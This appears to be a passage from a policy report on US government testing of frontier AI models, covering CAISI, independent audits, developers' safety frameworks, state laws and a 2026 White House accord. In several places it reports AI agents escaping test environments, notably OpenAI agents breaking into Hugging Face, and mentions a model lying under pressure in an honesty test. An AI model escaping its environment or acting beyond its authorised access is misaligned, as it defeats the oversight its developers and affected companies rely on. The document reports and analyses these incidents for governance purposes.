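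Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers build on one another's work and help businesses avoid unsafe products. After CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, some critics worried that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

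The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the data with the public. Unlike crash-test data, though, a detailed account of a jailbreak can help an attacker.

But the security argument supports withholding only particular details. For each evaluation, CAISI could publish the model's name, the dates of testing, the level of access and whether the developer changed anything as a result, waiting until launch day to list an unreleased model. None of this would tell a criminal how to carry out an attack. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models already include several scores for American models, which suggests that it could safely publish some scores as well.

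As another compromise, UK AISI often keeps its results on individual models private but publishes a trends report that combines research on more than 30 systems. This lets the public learn how fast capabilities and safeguards are changing, as UK AISI intended. But readers usually can't tell which company has the weakest protections, so the company feels no pressure to improve them.

### What independent auditors could add

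Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to check confidential information without publishing all of it. Independent auditors would see a company's internal records, interview its staff and examine its models, and then publish their conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Financial auditors already work in much the same way.

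Under the proposal, auditors would test a model before release and also examine how the company makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses AI internally. The published report would state what the auditors examined, what they concluded and why, and how confident readers should be in the result.

Brundage and colleagues defined four assurance levels to express that confidence. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached only the first level and that nobody could yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. The 2024 government tests of Sonnet and o1 look like first-level work, because the institutes had limited time and tested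 the versions the companies gave them.

This classification is the judgment of people who favour auditing, not a measurement of each developer, but it helps explain why more testing had not given the public much more assurance. Brundage and colleagues noted that developers usually give outsiders private access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. The 2024 memoranda fit that description well, because nobody outside the government and the two companies knows who could decide to publish.

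If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also wanted standard contract terms, to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and a separate body to supervise auditors. Audit results would expire when the system changed enough to undermine them, which could happen within days. OpenAI warned in the o1 card that the scores of the model in use might differ slightly from the published ones, which shows why results would need to expire.

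A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would create a similar system, in which CAISI would license independent organisations to audit advanced models, according to Transformer. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

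## Would developers have done the same without the guidance and the agreements?

Developers' published policies would probably look much the same. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon all published safety frameworks while they had no announced testing agreement with the US government. When Microsoft, Amazon and xAI explained their frameworks, they cited international commitments or state and European law, not the misuse guidance. The effect of the testing is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether someone else would have found the faults that government testers found in 2025.

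Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with companies that signed no agreement can show only the effect of the agreements. US AISI wrote its guidance for every developer, so there is no comparison group of American companies without it. Useful evidence of the guidance's effect is whether developers cite it, normally as NIST AI 800-1, and whether they follow practices they are unlikely to have picked up elsewhere.

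### Two signatories and five other developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve matter here:

| Developer | First announced US testing agreement | First framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | 2023 | 34% |
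| OpenAI | August 2024 | 2023 | 33% |
| Meta | None by May 2026 | 2025 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 2024 | 20% |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | None by May 2026 | 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | May 2026 | 2025 | 16% |

The two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, average about 34% and the other five about 19%, but the two were ahead before they signed. When METR compared safety frameworks in August 2024, it had only three to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) had added nine more, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and a draft from xAI. By the crudest measure, whether a company had a framework at all, the companies without agreements changed more in those months than the two signatories.

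The signatories' lead also depends on the subject. Anthropic is furthest ahead in governance, which covers matters such as internal audit and who makes decisions. It scored 49% there, while Microsoft, the best of the five companies without agreements, scored 24%. The guidance contains little on governance and much more on setting limits and matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, which Stelling and colleagues scored under risk analysis and evaluation. In that category, OpenAI scored 28%, Meta 27%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI 21% each. If the guidance or the agreements had pushed the two signatories ahead, this is one of the categories where a gap should have appeared.

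The individual scores are rough. The researchers had to judge how fully a document addressed each criterion, and they noted that another group had given Meta 5% in a broader rating.

The frameworks contain a good deal that the institute recommended. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), evaluators start with benchmarks of general ability and look for dangerous capabilities only if a model does well. They try to allow for the resources a real attacker would have, and they measure what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. That promise is firmer than Anthropic's was by then, although Anthropic had a testing agreement and Microsoft did not.

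Amazon likewise tests a model's maximum capabilities, then separately tests whether its safeguards are adequate. If a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the company will not release it until the safeguards are adequate. The institute made the same division in Objective 4.

#### Outside testing and model reports

Outside testing was common among these companies too. Amazon hires specialist firms and academics to attack its models. Microsoft brings in qualified third parties, though sometimes only to review tests that its own staff have run. xAI (2025) reported in August that independent assessors had tried its models on realistic hacking tasks and found that they performed below the level of a human professional. None of these documents describes government testers' months of work with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the testers attacked the systems and the companies fixed the weaknesses,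 but a company would not normally report that kind of work in a general policy.

Model reports varied more. Amazon published an evaluation of its Nova Premier model under its framework. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published another for Nova 2.0 Lite, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework left them out. AI Lab Watch noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI published its first model card with the final framework.

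Amazon published regular safety evaluations without an American agreement, while xAI, also without one, did not. An agreement might have made xAI more careful, but it probably would not have led the company to publish a model card, since the agreements as announced did not require companies to publish anything.

#### Who cites NIST AI 800-1?

Microsoft's framework refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two NIST documents on computer security, but does not mention the misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1). xAI also lists the AI Risk Management Framework among the standards it uses, but not the misuse guidance. Amazon names NIST in the body of its framework only as a place where companies can share their findings. All three companies refer to the Frontier Model Forum, a group that leading developers set up to share safety practices.

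The omission by Microsoft and xAI is stronger evidence than the silence of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and xAI had a reason to show that they followed recognised standards, and they looked for NIST documents to cite. They did not cite the one closest to the subject of their frameworks, probably because it was still a draft.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

The agreements look more effective than they were because of which companies signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic had written frameworks before anyone else in the table, and Anthropic had already argued for outside testing and let UK AISI test a model. They would probably have scored above the others in 2025 even without signing. Their models were also among the most capable, so they had more dangerous abilities to test for.

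But the companies without agreements had contact with the same institutions. Some of them, including Google DeepMind, gave UK AISI access to their models. Jackson noted that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belonged to the consortium that supported US AISI. In August 2025, nine months before NIST announced an agreement with it, xAI said it had worked with NIST, among others, to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its filters should block. If such contact improved these companies' practices, the gap between companies with and without agreements understates what government involvement achieved.

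Some of the effects would also not appear in public documents. Anthropic, for example, keeps a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It shares that list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A government expert who told Anthropic that an item was missing could have changed its policy without any public record of it.

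Seven companies are too few to tell which of these errors is larger. The comparison shows that developers did not need an agreement to adopt a framework, set thresholds or hire outside testers, but the agreements may still have helped them do those things better.

### Other pressures on developers

Developers faced at least five other sets of demands between 2023 and 2026. These overlap so much with the guidance that a company could have followed most of its advice without reading it.

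In the White House commitments of July 2023, a year before the first draft of the guidance, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. xAI was not among them and was the slowest of the seven to publish a model card, but one company is too few to establish a pattern. Later in 2023, Microsoft (2023) described its safety policies at the British government's request and organised them around NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which shows that a finished NIST document could shape how a company presented its work.

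At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publish frameworks that would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how each company would stay below them. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which explains why so many appeared early that year. Microsoft traces its framework to these commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with them. GovAI urged NIST to add frameworks of this kind to its guidance, which was behind the commitments on this point.

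The Seoul commitments were voluntary too, and some companies ignored them. Stelling and colleagues listed six signatories that had not published a framework, including the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so it could influence companies only as a threat. That threat applied to companies with and without agreements, and OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote to California lawmakers to object.

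Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and signing the EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show that they are meeting them. A company that signs has to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. In August 2025 METR (2025) published a sample framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, and in June 2026 xAI (2026) used terms from that chapter in its own framework.

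Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report any incident within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). President Biden's reporting rule had used the same computing threshold.

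SB 53 clearly affected developers' frameworks. In August 2025, xAI's framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On December 30, xAI (2025) issued a new version that it said complied with SB 53. This version replaced xAI's definition with the law's, under which the death or serious injury of more than 50 people is enough. It also listed the standards xAI uses, a subject on which the law requires disclosure. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework the same month. Microsoft updated its framework in February 2026, and its change log names SB 53, the EU code and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law. The update added sections on harmful manipulation and on loss of control, which is largely outside the misuse guidance.

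There is no comparable record of a developer changing its framework because of NIST AI 800-1. However, SB 53 did not make xAI's standards stricter. Both before and after the law, the company was prepared to release a model that answered just under 1 in 20 of the dangerous biology and chemistry questions in its internal test, or lied just under half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. SB 53 changed what xAI disclosed and how it defined a catastrophe, but the company still decided how much risk to accept.

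Companies also influenced lawmakers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. So SB 53 may have made compulsory what the leading developers were already doing, and its main effect may be on companies that lagged behind them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a de facto national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Illinois also requires independent verification of important disclosures.

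### How voluntary guidance can become a legal duty

NIST's advice can acquire legal force later, as SIIA had feared when it commented on the first draft.

One route is a statute that refers to outside standards. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares how several states have done this. Texas gives companies a defence if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework. Colorado's law, the example SIIA had used, originally went further and required businesses that use certain AI systems to have a risk programme aligned with such a framework. A state working group later proposed removing the references. California took a lighter approach in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The California State Assembly stressed in its analysis that the bill did not prescribe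 any particular standards.

A developer could therefore satisfy that part of SB 53 by citing the AI Risk Management Framework, as xAI does. It could also cite NIST AI 800-1, but it is doubtful whether a draft counts as a "national standard", and the law doesn't specifically mention this one. According to Fryc, other states' bills on advanced models use similarly general language. Liability bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont might give the guidance a larger role. They would protect developers from certain lawsuits if, among other things, the developers tested their systems in line with industry best practice. A court would then have to decide what best practice is, and the institute's detailed advice on red teams would be an obvious source.

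The other main route is negligence, which needs no new statute. Someone who has been harmed can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Official advice can also be evidence, even if it was voluntary. Fryc quotes a 2012 federal ruling that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive", are admissible on the standard of care.

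Suppose a developer releases a model without hiring an independent red team, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that damages a hospital's systems, and the hospital sues. The hospital's lawyers could use the guidance to show that a government agency had recommended independent red-teaming and that the developer could have foreseen this kind of attack. Foreseeability may matter more, because courts often excuse a company when someone else's misuse of its product was unforeseeable. The developer's lawyers would reply that the guidance was a draft, that few companies had adopted it, and that the institute itself had admitted that some of the guidance's objectives might not yet be achievable. The institute also weakened its recommendation on independent red teams in the second draft, which would help the defence.

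A developer that had followed the guidance would be in a better position but could still be found liable, because courts usually regard compliance with rules as necessary rather than sufficient. Companies that met industry standards have faced punitive damages for ignoring a danger they knew about. Negligence law also has practical limits. The hospital would have to prove that the harm would not have happened without this model, which may be very hard if the criminal used several. Most claims settle before a judge rules, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, there was little if any case law on the developers of general-purpose models.

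A company's own promises can also bind it, because California can fine a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its published framework. Stelling and colleagues thought it unclear, though, what would count as a violation. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. Any part of the guidance that a company copied into its framework would become enforceable under the same law. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks already relied on phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

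### Has a statute or lawsuit relied on the misuse guidance?

No state law appears to cite the misuse-risk guidance. The state laws that cite a NIST document cite the AI Risk Management Framework, and the California and New York laws on advanced models cite no NIST document.

The most prominent lawsuit so far is California's case against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on November 16, 2026. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its introduction, Bonta judges OpenAI by the company's own assurances and internal policies and does not mention NIST. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging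 Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

NIST AI 800-1 would have been of limited use to Bonta, because no malicious user was behind the attack. Its advice on halting development concerned the risk of theft, not the risk that a model would break out of a test. A lawsuit over a crime committed with a chatbot's help would show much more clearly whether courts will treat the guidance as evidence of reasonable care.

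## Did the agreements survive a change of government, and on what terms?

Both agreements were still running in May 2026, more than fifteen months after President Trump took office, and three more developers had just signed their own. By then the government had renegotiated the first two to fit its priorities, mainly national security and competition with other countries. During the rest of 2026, it also gave much of the related work to other agencies, the White House and the companies themselves.

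### What ended with the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. This removed the basis for the only mandatory part of the Biden administration's approach, the reporting rule for developers of the largest models. The testing agreements continued because each was a memorandum between a company and the institute.

The voluntary testing agreements outlived the compulsory reporting rule, which critics of soft law might not have expected. But the rule was easy to end because it depended on one president's order, which the next president could revoke alone. If Congress had put the rule in a statute, President Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

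The new administration also had little reason to end the agreements. They restricted nobody, so keeping them didn't conflict with its dislike of AI regulation, and they cost the government very little. Groups representing the companies had been lobbying Congress to make the institute permanent.

Still, the agreements were weaker without the order. Under the order, a company with a large enough model would have had to keep reporting its own red-team results even if it stopped cooperating with the institute. After January 2025, it could stop cooperating without having to report anything to the federal government.

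### A new name and a different mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute, which had never had the power to limit anyone, but it signalled to companies that the new centre would be on their side.

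CAISI kept much of the institute's old job. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines on the security of AI systems. It would also be the industry's main contact in the government for testing, much the same role that President Biden had set out for the institute in his October 2024 memorandum.

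Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI would assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) in the foreign ones. It would track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help American standards dominate internationally. Opposing foreign regulation is in some tension with assessing American systems, because a damaging report on an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for their rules.

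The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. President Biden's memorandum had also asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The new list did not exclude these dangers, but in June 2025 an official could easily have called them speculative. That position became much harder to defend after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

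Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that July, saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

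Later events support both readings. Testing continued, and by September 2025 CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed. But every full evaluation CAISI has published since the renaming has been of a Chinese model. The new mission left the companies' cooperation with the government mostly intact but changed how the government used the results.

### Five developers on renegotiated terms

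On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same release, NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST did not say when CAISI renegotiated them, who asked for it, or what either company gained or gave up.

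The texts of the new memoranda do not appear to be public either, so the best available comparison is between NIST's two announcements:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Stated purpose | Evaluate capabilities and risks, and find ways to reduce the risks | Encourage voluntary product improvements; inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition |
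| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Other participants | UK AISI, on suggested safety improvements | Evaluators from across the US government |

The clearest improvement was in coverage. Of the seven American developers compared in the previous section, only Meta and Amazon now had no announced agreement. This was also fairer to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been giving the government access to their models while it had no such access to their competitors' models.

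Classified testing could make the results more useful because government experts can ask about the actual threats they worry about, instead of the harmless substitutes that UK AISI had used. Through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, experts from several agencies also give CAISI regular feedback, which helps make up for its small staff.

The renegotiation probably didn't produce all of this, though. National Security Agency (NSA) specialists had already helped with the o1 tests in 2024, and by September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying models with some or all protections removed. The new memoranda may only record what the two companies were already doing. The omission of UK AISI from a press release also doesn't prove that its role had ended.

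The change of purpose matters more to the public. A government that tests a model mainly to reduce its risks has to tell the developer what it found, and may want to tell users too, but one that mainly wants to understand capabilities and compare countries can keep the results within the government. NIST still listed product improvements among the aims, so developers could expect some feedback, but it did not promise to publish results.

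Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, explained the expansion by saying that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding the most advanced AI, and that the agreements would help the centre do more of it "at a critical moment". Axios described the announcement as a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight, possibly including clearance of new models before release. As in August 2024, when California's SB 1047 bill was awaiting the governor's decision, companies were signing a voluntary agreement while officials discussed stricter measures.

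### A separate framework for cyber testing

Less than a month later, the administration began to build a second system with President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026. The order led to both the classified cyber assessments and a voluntary testing framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was finished.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the framework covers tests of how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, which should be done before the model is widely available. A White House official said the work had met its deadline and talks about the next steps were under way. Stanciuc noted that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. However, the order predated the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have been the original reason for the order.

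*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the framework, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using the framework. There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worried American officials most. But these risks don't justify concealing which companies take part, how long the government has for testing or what happens after an alarming result. The 2024 memoranda also left these questions unanswered.

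The administration's framework partly replaced the 2024 arrangement for cyber risk. CAISI kept a role in testing models, but it now shared work on cyber risk with agencies such as the NSA, which have far more money and knowledge of real attacks. Their involvement probably makes the tests better but the results less likely to be published.

The cyber tests did not cover biological or chemical risks. For those risks, the agreements with CAISI were still the main known way for the American government to examine a model before release.

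### Washington before London

The US and UK governments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

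A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, announced that only a set of American organisations had access, and said it was working with the government to extend access to other countries as quickly as possible.

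The government's reason makes sense for ordinary users. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, defenders benefit from having it first, and US AISI had suggested this kind of head start in the second draft of its guidance. The same reason makes less sense for a testing institute such as UK AISI, which uses its early access to look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. When the developer repairs them, American users are safer too.

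This weakened the 2024 arrangement, perhaps seriously. Much of the best public evidence that government testing improves safeguards comes from UK AISI, which is also much larger than the American institute. The British testers lose only some time if American agencies finish early, but if the American review lasts until launch, the company has to release the model without hearing from UK AISI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's model.

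The episode also shows that the parties to a voluntary arrangement with a government do not always have equal power. The US government had already used its export powers against Anthropic's models that June, so Anthropic would probably think carefully before refusing a White House request, even one with no announced legal force.

### The Accord and its outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

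1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

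This is in some ways broader than the 2024 agreements. It covers all of a model's development and deals with models that act against their developers' intentions, which the misuse guidance left out. Mascellino linked this part of the Accord to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Meta and Nvidia, which had no announced testing agreements in May, also signed the Accord. Microsoft had one but did not sign.

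But the Accord gives the government no access to a model. The outside check comes from an auditor that the company hires and that reports to a committee of the company's board. A board committee is enough under the Accord, whereas US AISI's first draft had left unclear whether a company's own safety board would be independent enough.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Basu wrote that the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official answer to a series of alarming safety failures. The signatories did leave open turning the measures into law later.

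OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that voluntary measures were not enough. In a September 9 post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He acknowledged that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks. He wanted states to fill the gap until Congress acted.

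After two years in a voluntary testing agreement, OpenAI was now asking for compulsory rules. This was a considerable change from August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 and argued that such rules were a federal matter. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one that would set up a process to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another that would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's support does not show how it would comply with such laws, and it wanted the federal rules to be carefully targeted.

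#### The deadlines set in December

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
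- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because the public can at least ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. But they apply mainly to setting up the system. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet its deadline even if the first audit took two years.

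The quality of the standards is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies committed to minimum "internal" standards. That wording suggests that each company, or perhaps the group, will write its own. The companies did agree in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they agree on demanding standards, an auditor will have firm rules to test against. Otherwise, an audit could show that a company followed its rules, but not that the rules were good.

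The reported terms of the Accord include none of the protections that Brundage and colleagues proposed to keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies.

The Accord therefore supplements the 2024 agreements more than it replaces them, at least on paper. Government testers can attack a model while private auditors examine how the company runs its controls. The danger is that officials come to treat the audits as a substitute for government testing. The public would then know even less than it does now, because it rarely hears about the government tests and may never hear about the audits.

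### Whom does the centre answer to?

By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in less than three years. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October 12 report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the American tests were done.

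The Associated Press followed on November 8 with a broader claim from two former government officials that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The two reports probably describe parts of the same change, but neither describes it fully.

Officials offered different explanations. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was probably already helping to run it by the time of the May agreements, and October's plan only made that arrangement more visible.

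Critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings. They also told the Associated Press that the executive branch might be politicising decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

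The centre was never fully independent. Raimondo, a political appointee, chose its first director, and Lutnick renamed it and rewrote its mission without asking Congress. But it was part of NIST, an agency whose reputation depends on measuring things accurately whoever is in power. According to Basu, President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. His White House staff therefore have more to lose from a bad report on a leading American model than NIST's scientists do.

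The 2024 institute could do little more than advise the developer when it found a problem. Officials close to the president can do much more, as the government's successful request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 showed. Moving the centre closer to the White House would make its warnings less independent but could make them more effective.

No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. But outsiders would be unlikely to notice one, because the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Without publication, the case for trusting its results depends much more on who supervises it.

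The centre also lacked a leader who might have resisted pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out in spring 2026 after four days as director. Fall replaced him and resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that President Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By August, OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.
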